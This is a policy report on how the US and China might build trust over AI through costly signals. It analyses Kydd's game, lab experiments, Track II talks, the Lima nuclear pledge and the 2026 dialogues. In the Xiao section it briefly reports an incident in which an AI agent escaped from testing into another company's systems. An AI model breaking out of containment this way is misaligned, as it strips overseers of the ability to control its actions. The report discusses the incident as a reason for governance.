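# Costly signals of reassurance in US–China AI confidence-building

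## Kydd's model: how a costly first step builds trust

In international relations, reassurance means convincing another state that one does not intend to exploit its cooperation. This is hard because states cannot see each other's plans, and the things a state does to protect itself often threaten others. To its neighbour, a country that arms out of fear looks much like one that arms for conquest. The neighbour arms in reply, the first country takes this as proof that its fears were justified, and two states that only wanted to be safe end up in an arms race. Scholars call this the security dilemma. John Herz and Herbert Butterfield described it at the start of the 1950s, and Robert Jervis wrote the classic account in the 1970s.

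The United States and China may face a version of this problem over artificial intelligence. Neither government knows what the other would do with a large lead in AI. Either could show restraint, for example by keeping AI out of a class of weapons or slowing the training of its most capable systems, but it would be left weaker if the other side pressed on. So each has a reason to press on even if neither wants to dominate the other. Proposals for AI confidence-building measures (hotlines, notifications, joint statements and other steps meant to reduce mistrust or misunderstanding between rivals) often assume that one state can show through its actions that it would return restraint rather than take advantage of it.

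In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish mistrust (uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do) from misperception (a faulty view of what it did) and misunderstanding (uncertainty about what it has seen or now believes). As an example, they cite Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans thought consistent with the status quo but China saw as a significant escalation. The best-known model of reassurance is narrower, because its players are unsure only of each other's motives.

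### Two rounds and two kinds of state

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out this model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it further in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. The model has two kinds of state. A benign state (Kydd's word is "trustworthy") prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side. A hostile state ("untrustworthy") prefers exploiting the other side's cooperation to returning it. Both fear cooperating while the other side defects.

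The benign state has the preferences of a player in the stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The hostile state has the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma, who does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

Play goes as follows.

1. Each state learns its own kind but not the other's. It believes that the other is benign with probability t, which Kydd calls trust.
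2. Both states choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in this round are those of the second round multiplied by a number α, the first-step stakes. If α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second.
3. Each state sees what the other did and revises its trust.
4. Both choose again, at full stakes, and the game ends.

Kydd's own illustration, which Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, quotes, is a trade treaty followed by a more important security treaty.

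The outcome of the game depends on t and α. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the possibilities. If trust is high and the first round is small, every state cooperates in that round. Benign states do so sincerely, while hostile states are waiting to exploit the larger second round. This is a pooling outcome, meaning that both types act alike in the first round, so cooperation reveals nothing about a state's type. If trust is low and the first round is large, the types also pool, but neither cooperates in either round. If trust is low and the stakes are very small, hostile states sometimes cooperate as bait, and cooperation is then weak evidence that a state is benign.

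Kydd focuses on the separating outcome, which arises when trust is low and the stakes are moderate. Benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states do not, so a state's first move shows whether it is benign. Two benign states that identify each other this way then cooperate when more is at stake.

(There is one further possibility at every level of trust and stakes: everyone defects throughout, because everyone expects everyone else to. Kydd sets it aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the ground that benign states with enough trust would hardly settle on defection when cooperation pays both of them better. That seems fair. It does mean that the model proves reassurance possible rather than inevitable.)

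A benign state may be willing to go first when a hostile one is not because it gives up less by cooperating. Being exploited hurts both equally, but a hostile state that cooperates also passes up a chance to exploit the other side, which is what it most wants. A benign state doesn't value that chance, and cooperating may gain it the partner it was hoping for. Kydd's central result is therefore that benign states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than hostile states will.

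A hostile state can offer verbal reassurance as easily as a friendly one. Such statements are called cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whatever its intentions. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, built a model in which cheap talk often fails even between states that mean well. The states in the model are unsure about military technology rather than each other's character. Each has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of whether attack has the advantage over defence. A state whose estimate clearly favours attack will defect. A state whose estimate favours attack somewhat less fears that its counterpart's favours it more, so it defects as well. The same fear then leads states with progressively better estimates to defect, until no estimate is good enough for a state to cooperate. Letting one of the two states speak before they act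 does not change this outcome.

Using a different model, however, Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in 2004 that talk can raise the chance of cooperation when states are unsure of each other's costs of arming. Kydd's argument doesn't depend on whether talk works, because it relies on costly signals, which are acts that reveal a state's intentions because a hostile state would find them too costly to imitate.

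Kydd's historical case is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who in the late 1980s took a series of steps that an expansionist would have avoided, many of them without waiting for the West to match them. Kydd counts the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as the first important costly signal among them. The case fits the model well, but that is weak evidence for the model, because the game has so many possible outcomes that some version of it would fit most histories.

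### How large the step must be

Yoder and Haynes chose simple payoffs to test the model in a laboratory, and the same numbers show how the first step has to be sized. These are the payoffs for the second round, in dollars:

| Outcome | To a benign state | To a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It exploits the other | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The other exploits it | 0 | 0 |

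The following calculation uses these payoffs but is original to this report. It matches the outcomes their paper lists for all 18 combinations of trust and stakes in the experiment, two of which fall exactly on an edge.

Start with a hostile state that is thinking of faking. If it cooperates in round one it gives up α/3 whatever the other side does: it gets 2/3 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of 1/3 against a defector (all times α). In return, if the other side turns out to be benign, it has fooled a partner who will cooperate in round two, and it collects 1 there instead of 1/3. So it pays α/3 for certain to gain 2/3 with probability t. Faking does not pay as long as α/3 is at least 2t/3, which is to say

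α ≥ 2t.

A benign state does a different sum. Against a hostile counterpart it too loses α/3 by cooperating. Against a benign one it gains α/3 in the first round, since it prefers 1 to 2/3, and another 2/3 in the second, where the two carry on cooperating. The risk is worth taking if t(α/3 + 2/3) ≥ (1 − t)α/3. For t below one half, that simplifies to

α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

If t is one half or more, α has no upper limit, because a benign state would risk cooperating even in a single round. If t is below one half, the first step separates benign states from hostile ones only when α lies between the two bounds.

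| Trust (t) | Smallest workable α | Largest workable α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The range of workable first steps never disappears, but it narrows quickly as trust falls. At a trust of one third, the largest workable step is three times the smallest, so two governments could misjudge badly and still choose a step that works. At a trust of one tenth, if the later agreement is worth 100 to each side, the first step must be worth between 20 and 25. If it is worth 18, some hostile states will fake it, and if it is worth 27, benign states won't take it. A step worth 22 works only if trust is between 0.09 and 0.11. No government knows its own trust in a rival that precisely, let alone the rival's trust in it.

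Making the first step slightly too large does more damage than making it slightly too small. A step that is slightly too small attracts some imitators, so it carries less information, but it still carries some. If the step is slightly too large, benign states refuse it and nobody learns anything. The exact figures depend on the payoffs used here, but the shrinking of the range of workable stakes as trust falls does not. Yoder and Haynes note that it also happens in Kydd's model.

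### Does a workable step always exist?

In a passage of his 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd writes that benign states can reach cooperation "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". They need only start smaller. He was arguing against offensive realism, the school associated with John Mearsheimer, which holds that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must plan for the worst. Critics from that school describe what they call a Goldilocks problem, in which any gesture risky enough to be believed is too dangerous for a frightened state to make. Kydd replies that a gesture of the right size can be both believable and safe enough to make.

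A more recent result seems to contradict Kydd. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, whose work appears in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, argue that domestic policy is a safer signal. They begin with a two-round game much like Kydd's, except that both rounds matter equally. They find that below some minimum level of trust, a benign state will not risk the first step, and neither side ever cooperates.

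The contradiction is only apparent, because Kydd lets the states shrink the step, while McManus and her coauthors hold its size fixed. In the worked example with α set at 1, the benign state cooperates only if t is at least one quarter. Below that, a step of this size cannot build trust, and only a smaller one can. Building trust from such a low starting point therefore depends on whether a state can divide what it has to offer. A treaty can cover ten missiles or a thousand, but it is less obvious how to divide a promise about AI into smaller steps.

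### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people will take a first step of the right size and whether the other side will believe it. They had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. In each play, the software paired subjects at random, made each one benign or hostile by giving them the corresponding payoffs, and told both the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that their counterpart was benign. The first-round stakes varied from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players saw what their counterpart had done, guessed their counterpart's type for a small reward, and said how sure they were before playing the second round.

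The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicts. Hostile players cooperated fairly often when the first round was nearly worthless, and much less once it was worth something. Benign players cooperated at a steady rate up to stakes of about 0.6, then began to cooperate less. The share of cooperative first moves that came from benign players rose from under 60% at stakes of 0.2 to nearly 85% at stakes of 2. Observers raised their trust more after a cooperative move at higher stakes. Pairs of benign players therefore did best at moderate stakes, where cooperative moves were both fairly common and fairly believable.

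Even at the most favourable stakes, benign pairs cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time across all levels of trust. With trust at two thirds, cooperation peaked at 54%, in conditions where the model predicts that they always cooperate. With trust at one third, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1, a range that includes values inside the separating window. Initial distrust greatly reduced cooperation, although the model predicts that a well-chosen step can overcome it.

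Some of this was plain pessimism. When a rational benign player should have cooperated in the first round, players defected 43.4% of the time, and this cost them money. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating first brought in an expected 91 cents, compared with 65 for defecting. Players who defected in such conditions also learned less. After watching a counterpart cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for players who had cooperated, and they guessed the counterpart's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave.

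It is unclear how far these results carry over to governments. Officials have more experience than undergraduates and may reason more carefully, in which case the experiment understates what reassurance can do. But the students faced an easier decision than a government considering whether to hold back on AI would, because they knew t and α exactly, saw every move, and could lose at most a dollar.

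### What the model takes for granted

Yoder argues in his 2026 article that the assumptions in models of reassurance have tended to make reassurance look easier than it is. Several of his examples come from US–China relations. Five assumptions matter most for AI.

1. Each side sees the other's step. In the game both learn for certain, before the second round, who cooperated. A state that could defect in secret would collect the trust without paying for it.

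2. Both sides understand what the step means and how large it is. Yoder points to the South China Sea, where China's claims could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. Washington cares far more about some of these than others, so the same behaviour can be alarming or nearly irrelevant depending on the motive behind it. Kydd's states never face this puzzle, and they also agree on the value of α.

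3. The step costs a hostile state more than a benign one. Cutting arms hampers an aggressor, but it also leaves a peaceful state more exposed, including to third parties. If benign states will therefore send only weak signals, hostile states can afford to copy them.

4. Intentions stay the same between the rounds, and so do the pressures that lead a state to act on them or hide them. A rising power has good reason to behave well while it is weak. In the early 2000s, Yoder writes, American observers had great difficulty reading China's cooperation for this reason: a China with incompatible goals would have cooperated too, and waited.

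5. The later prize is in proportion to the first step. Since α is a ratio, a large enough second round can make almost any first step too small to tell benign from hostile.

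## The case for confidence-building: Track II talks, the nuclear pledge and the 2026 dialogue

Supporters of confidence-building agree that Washington and Beijing should talk about AI, but for different reasons. Some think a series of small steps can show each government that the other means well, which is a gentler version of Kydd's argument. Others think the two governments needn't trust each other, because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten both. These reasons lead to different judgments of the results. For example, a hotline that reveals nothing about either government's intentions has failed if it was meant to build trust, but may still succeed if it was meant to keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

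### Building trust in small steps

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It distinguishes four kinds, which differ mainly in when the sender bears the cost.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A policy statement, a vote in an international body, a public promise to test models |
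| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though its later actions can offset some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems |

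CSET uses "costly" more loosely than Kydd does, counting a signal as costly if the sender will suffer for breaking its word. In Kydd's model, the cost must also be one that a benign state would accept and a hostile state would not. Spending billions on facilities for testing military AI is a sunk cost, but a government planning aggression would build the same facilities because it also wants weapons that work. Accounting for chips is more promising. A state that meant to train a secret military system would have to hide some of its chips or do without them, while a state with no such plan would mostly lose some privacy. Installment costs such as this therefore seem closest to what Kydd requires, but none of the official steps described below included one.

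*Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman, 2025), published by the Toda Peace Institute, a research institute in Tokyo, offers a fuller plan for getting started. It proposes that each country begin with unilateral steps that carry little political risk at home and suit its existing priorities. If the other country responds in kind, harder steps become politically possible and mistrust gradually declines. The stronger country typically moves first. Freeman rates seeking an agreement on military AI as a high political risk for Washington, because both parties in Congress support export controls and would accuse the president of going soft. Beijing would face little political risk in seeking talks on guidelines for military AI, by Freeman's estimate.

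These are domestic political costs, not the costs in Kydd's model. If a step already suits a government's priorities, a hostile government can take it too, producing a pooling outcome in which the step doesn't distinguish hostile governments from trustworthy ones. Freeman's best answer is that bold gestures are not available. Someone has to begin, and a leader who would never survive a large concession may survive a small one.

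Whether small steps add up depends on how a hostile state behaves. Suppose, for illustration, that trust starts at 0.2, a benign state always takes a small step, and a hostile state fakes it 80% of the time. One such step raises trust to 0.24. If the hostile state decided afresh each time, five in a row would raise it to 0.43. But a state that is biding its time decides once to play along and then takes all five steps, so trust is still 0.24 at the end. A long series of gestures can build trust only if the gestures grow until one of them is more than a faker would accept.

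Another plan from the same institute, *US-China Reassurance* by the political scientist Kai He (2025), does have steps that grow. It starts with public commitments, such as a statement that the United States does not seek regime change in China. Next come acts of restraint, such as limits on deploying certain weapons, then informal norms of competition, and finally formal regimes. Kai He warns that a rival may read reassurance as weakness, and that a country whose restraint goes unanswered may feel betrayed. The acts of restraint are the first step at which a hostile state would lose something, and also the first that is hard to carry out.

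### Shared interest without trust

The opposing view is that all this is unnecessary, at least for now. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, shortly before the two governments' September talks, is the clearest American statement of this view. It argues that serious talks about slowing AI development require only that both sides grasp how bad it would be to lose control of the most advanced models. China's Communist Party wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten that. The party probably worries less about Chinese labs, which it thinks it can control, than about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors. It therefore has a selfish reason to find out what Washington is doing about the risk.

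The think tank proposed five outcomes for the talks: an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a promise to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The promise to publish research is the best example of a step that needs no trust. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing this research even if China published none, since safer Chinese models would also be less dangerous to Americans.

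Slowing down is different because a country that slows alone gives up its position and gets only part of the safety it wanted. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, put the problem bluntly on 8 September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Shared interest is enough to start a conversation about pacing, which is all the think tank claims, but to carry out a slowdown, each side would need either some trust or a way to check on the other.

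Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), makes a Chinese version of the argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals offers the clearest opening for early cooperation. Xiao also suggests that agencies name emergency contact points, because a government that distrusts its rival may mistake a technical failure for an attack and have little time to check.

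Even so, Xiao thinks trust matters. In Xiao's view, official talks will probably make progress only with "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and it would help if neither government imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings authors MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take a position between the two camps. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and how they reduce specific risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons misuse and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls and China's open-source policy. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once contact had restored some trust.

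It seems sensible to start with steps that need no trust, but the later stage is the weak point. Even a hostile government would want to learn how its rival tests models, so its attendance at expert meetings is little evidence of what it would do with an advantage. The exchanges could go well for years without making either side more certain of the other's intentions.

### What Track II talks have produced

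Much of the groundwork has taken place in Track II dialogues, in which non-officials from two countries discuss matters that divide their governments. Brookings and CISS have run one on AI and national security since 2019, with former officials, retired officers, scholars and technologists. In 2020 its leaders, the retired US general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published companion essays on limits for military AI. The group has since produced a bilingual glossary of AI terms, which is useful because the two governments often use the same words for different things.

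The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. Since 2023 they have brought together prominent researchers from China and the West, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

The effect on officials is hard to trace, but there are some signs of contact. After the September 2026 summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, described what the next official round should cover in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said it had spoken with central participants in US–China Track II talks, as well as a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. The first item it listed was a common standard for classifying AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a severe loss of control.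 Scientists in the unofficial dialogues had been working on much the same question. Xinhua's *Глава МИД КНР призвал к совместным усилиям Китая и США* (2026) reported that in October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed joint governance of AI with two American non-officials, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman.

Chinese officials and state media do talk to these people, but that doesn't show that the conversations changed any policy. Xiao, an insider, writes that the main obstacles are now political rather than technical.

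A hostile state would lose almost nothing by allowing Track II talks. The participants can't commit their government, which can disown them at any time and learn from whatever they bring home. Individual participants may risk more than their governments. Xiao argues that researchers need to be able to join such talks without fearing that doing so will make future travel or academic exchanges harder.

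### Geneva and the nuclear pledge

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about US technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and more than two years passed before they held another official dialogue on AI.

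The two countries did make progress on one subject, human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had committed itself to such control in 2022, and Britain and France had taken the same position. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to join them. China did not take up the invitation. In July it suspended arms-control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan, and in September it declined to endorse a document on responsible military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

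Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that both leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese account included the same commitment on nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to give AI control of its weapons. He said the statement addressed a long-term risk and mattered because the two powers had reached an understanding in an area where progress had been difficult.

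Sullivan's explanation is also the best argument that the pledge required little sacrifice. A hostile state would have lost nothing by making it, because even an aggressive leader wants to decide personally when to use nuclear weapons. China's leaders, who keep the armed forces under close party control, had particularly little reason to delegate the decision to a machine. Neither side accepted any inspection, and the wording left both free to use AI in early warning, intelligence analysis and advice to leaders during a crisis, where the temptation to automate is stronger.

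MacCarthy and Schonander admire the pledge, but their account of it supports this view. They write that each government thought the restraint was a good idea for its own reasons and would have kept to it whatever the other did. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce it. In Kydd's terms, the stakes of the first step were close to zero, and at that level both kinds of state cooperate.

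The opposing argument starts with China's earlier refusals. If Beijing had nothing to lose by making the statement, it is odd that it declined to make it for so long. Presumably it saw some drawback, such as appearing to accept an American agenda on arms control while its own arsenal was much smaller. By agreeing in Lima, China showed that it would sometimes accept that drawback. The pledge also had Xi's personal authority behind it, so a Chinese officer who wanted to automate launch decisions would now have to argue against the leader's public position. This is an example of what CSET calls "tying hands", and it may work inside a government even when outsiders can't see whether the promise is being kept.

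These points are fair. The pledge was evidence that China would negotiate with the United States about AI and nuclear weapons, which many people had reason to doubt. But it was very weak evidence about whether China would exploit American restraint, and even weaker evidence about whether the United States would exploit Chinese restraint, since Washington was only repeating a policy it had already announced.

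### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Under Donald Trump, official contact resumed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. This goal was easy to agree on, since even a government that hoped to dominate its rival would want to keep such models from terrorists. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two sides' accounts of the summit as a whole and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

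The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted to keep AI safety separate from disputes over trade and export controls. After Xi's later state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

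The American and Chinese texts on the 2026 dialogue differ on its name and timing. The White House reported that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

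Neither text specified how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. A person involved in the talks on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the governments planned to discuss specifics in November. According to the account, the missing details were which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

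On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

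The presidents met on 19 November. The next day, in what looked like a significant result, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters story in AsiaOne, 2026).

If both governments kept to this promise, they would give up more than they did in Lima. Armed forces have reasons to let machines act without waiting for a person, especially where speed decides the outcome, and a state intent on winning a war would be reluctant to lose that option. But the evidence that China agreed is weaker than it was in Lima, where both governments published the commitment, and a hostile state would lose nothing by letting an American official describe its position on television. Xinhua's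 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports only that Xi said the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which is nearly what he had said at a conference in July. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

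Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid this kind of timing. Washington may have had good reasons, but anyone in Beijing trying to judge American intentions would probably give more weight to the restrictions than to the talks.

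It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. In October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Neither Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen nor the Chinese report of the summit mentions a session of the dialogue. Five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. No agreement on testing methods or rules for the incident channel had yet been made public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

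The incident channel may still prove the most useful product of the year. Neither side gave anything up by agreeing to it, so the agreement is not evidence of either side's intentions, but the channel could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that worries Xiao. A government that used it to report a serious failure in one of its own models, before its rival had found out, would be exposing a weakness that a hostile state would prefer to hide. Such a report would be a more convincing signal than anything the two governments have announced so far. The history of military hotlines gives some reason to doubt that the channel would be used this way. Freeman notes that China has often cut off access to hotlines or declined to use them during crises, when they matter most.

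## Whether restraint in AI costs a hostile state more than a benign one

The steps Washington and Beijing have taken so far required them to give up very little. The obvious remedy is to give up more, but doubters argue that this may not help with AI, because a state that expected to win everything later would sacrifice almost anything now to keep its rival calm.

The fullest statement of this problem is *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), by Patell and Guest, who would like reassurance to work. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They start with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. They think it far from clear that AI could give anyone such a lead. But if Beijing came to believe that it could,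 and that the United States would gain that lead first, it might be tempted to attack before that happened.

### A larger prize and changing intentions

A signal of restraint has to convince other states that the sender will still behave well when it is far stronger than it is today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty of a hundred billion dollars would hurt the United States now, but it might matter little to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence of benign intent when other powers can still punish a state.

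Their type shift problem is that intentions may change. Kydd's states keep the same motives from one round to the next, but real governments get new leaders, and leaders can change their minds. A leader who has no wish to dominate China may develop one once domination becomes possible. In the paper's formal version, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change is greater than its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss under a dominant power. If the second loss were 20 times the first, the rival would attack when the chance exceeded 5%. Beijing could therefore have reason to attack even if it were certain that today's American leaders were benign.

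That derivation assumes that a state which turned hostile would use its advantage. But by the paper's own reasoning, a large enough penalty would deter any government from doing so, whatever its motives. Changing intentions therefore do more damage to signals that only reveal what a state wants than to arrangements that make exploitation unprofitable.

### Why each kind of signal weakens

Patell and Guest test the four kinds of costly signal that CSET applied to AI. In their model, state A chooses how large a signal to send, and state B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not attack, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. A benefits from using it only if A is hostile.

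Sunk costs are the least effective signal because a hostile state gains more than a benign one from looking harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A would lose 10 in the war and that a hostile A would gain 50 by exploiting the advantage. A benign A will spend up to 10 to avoid the war, while a hostile A will spend up to 60, because it avoids the war and also gets to dominate B. Any expense large enough to deter the hostile state would also deter the benign one. The hostile state will therefore copy any signal the benign one would send, wait, and exploit its rival later.

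Installment costs fail for the same reason. A state incurs them whether or not it uses its advantage, so they don't change whether it will later want to use it. This only partly weakens the case for chip accounting, which CSET lists as an installment cost, because chip accounting is valuable mainly because it hinders secret systems, not because it is expensive.

Tying hands targets hostile states better, because a state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. But it is hard to find someone to impose the penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer growing rich in peace to ruling as a tyrant, but that it would probably be too small to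 make the promise convincing on its own.

They are more hopeful about reducible costs, where a state puts up something valuable and recovers it by behaving well. This is closer to a builder's performance bond than to Gorbachev's actions. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as what a hostile state would gain by breaking it (50 in the example), both hostile and benign states promise restraint and keep the promise. B learns nothing about A's character, but it doesn't need to, since A keeps the promise either way.

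The result for sunk costs depends on the model's assumption that a benign A gains nothing from peace except the absence of war, whereas Kydd's benign states also want a partner. If a benign A valued a lasting settlement at 30, it would spend up to 40 to reassure B, still less than the 60 a hostile A would spend. If it valued the settlement at 55, it would spend up to 65, so an expense of 62 would distinguish it from a hostile A. Sunk costs can therefore reassure B only if a benign state values partnership more than a hostile state values domination. That is plausible in a dispute over fishing rights, but much less so when the stake is an AI lead that might last indefinitely.

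### The same problem in Kydd's game

A larger prize also eliminates the range of workable first steps in Kydd's game. The following calculation is original to this report and uses the payoffs from the earlier worked example.

Let G be what a hostile state gets in the second round by exploiting a cooperator. It was 1 before, and everything else stays the same. Faking cooperation in the first round still costs the hostile state α/3. In return, with probability t, it now collects G instead of 1/3. Faking does not pay as long as α/3 ≥ t(G − 1/3), which is to say

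α ≥ t(3G − 1).

With G at 1 this is the old condition, α ≥ 2t. The benign state's sum doesn't contain G, so for trust below one half it still accepts a step of at most 2t/(1 − 2t). The two conditions can both hold only if

G ≤ 1/3 + 2/(3(1 − 2t)).

| Trust (t) | Largest G at which any first step works | α at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
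| 0.10 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.11 |

Kydd advises distrustful states to start smaller, but beyond these limits that no longer helps. At a trust of one tenth, a prize just 17% larger than before rules out every possible first step. At a trust of one half or more, a benign state will accept a step of any size, so a workable one always exists, but it may be impractically large. If G is 10 and trust is one half, the first step must matter 14.5 times as much as the round it is meant to prepare for.

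The larger prize weakens the signal as much because it is available only in the second round as because of its size. If it were also available in the first round, scaled by α like the other payoffs, a hostile state that cooperated would be passing up something it badly wanted. A step with α at 1 would then separate the two kinds of state however large G grew, provided trust was between one quarter and one half. A government could send this kind of signal by leaving a commanding lead in AI unused, but only once it had that lead.

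### Doubt about the prize, and chips as collateral

Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it to destroy anyone. The adversary may also expect to catch up. In those conditions, the United States only needs to reduce the adversary's fear below the level at which war looks attractive. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it against China's survival. The overall risk is 8%, above the 5% limit in the earlier example. A signal that only halved the last figure would lower the risk to 4%.

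This is a good reply, but it works better for states that already trust each other somewhat. If a hostile state sees a 5% chance of a prize worth 20 and otherwise expects the ordinary gain of 1, its expected gain, G, is 1.95. A workable first step then exists at a trust of one third but not at one tenth. The state's doubt about the prize may also fade as AI improves.

Another reply is to ensure that a state would lose as much from exploiting the other side as it would gain. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay abroad indefinitely because they remain useful there, whereas money in escrow has to be returned at some point, after which its owner could break the commitment without losing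 it.

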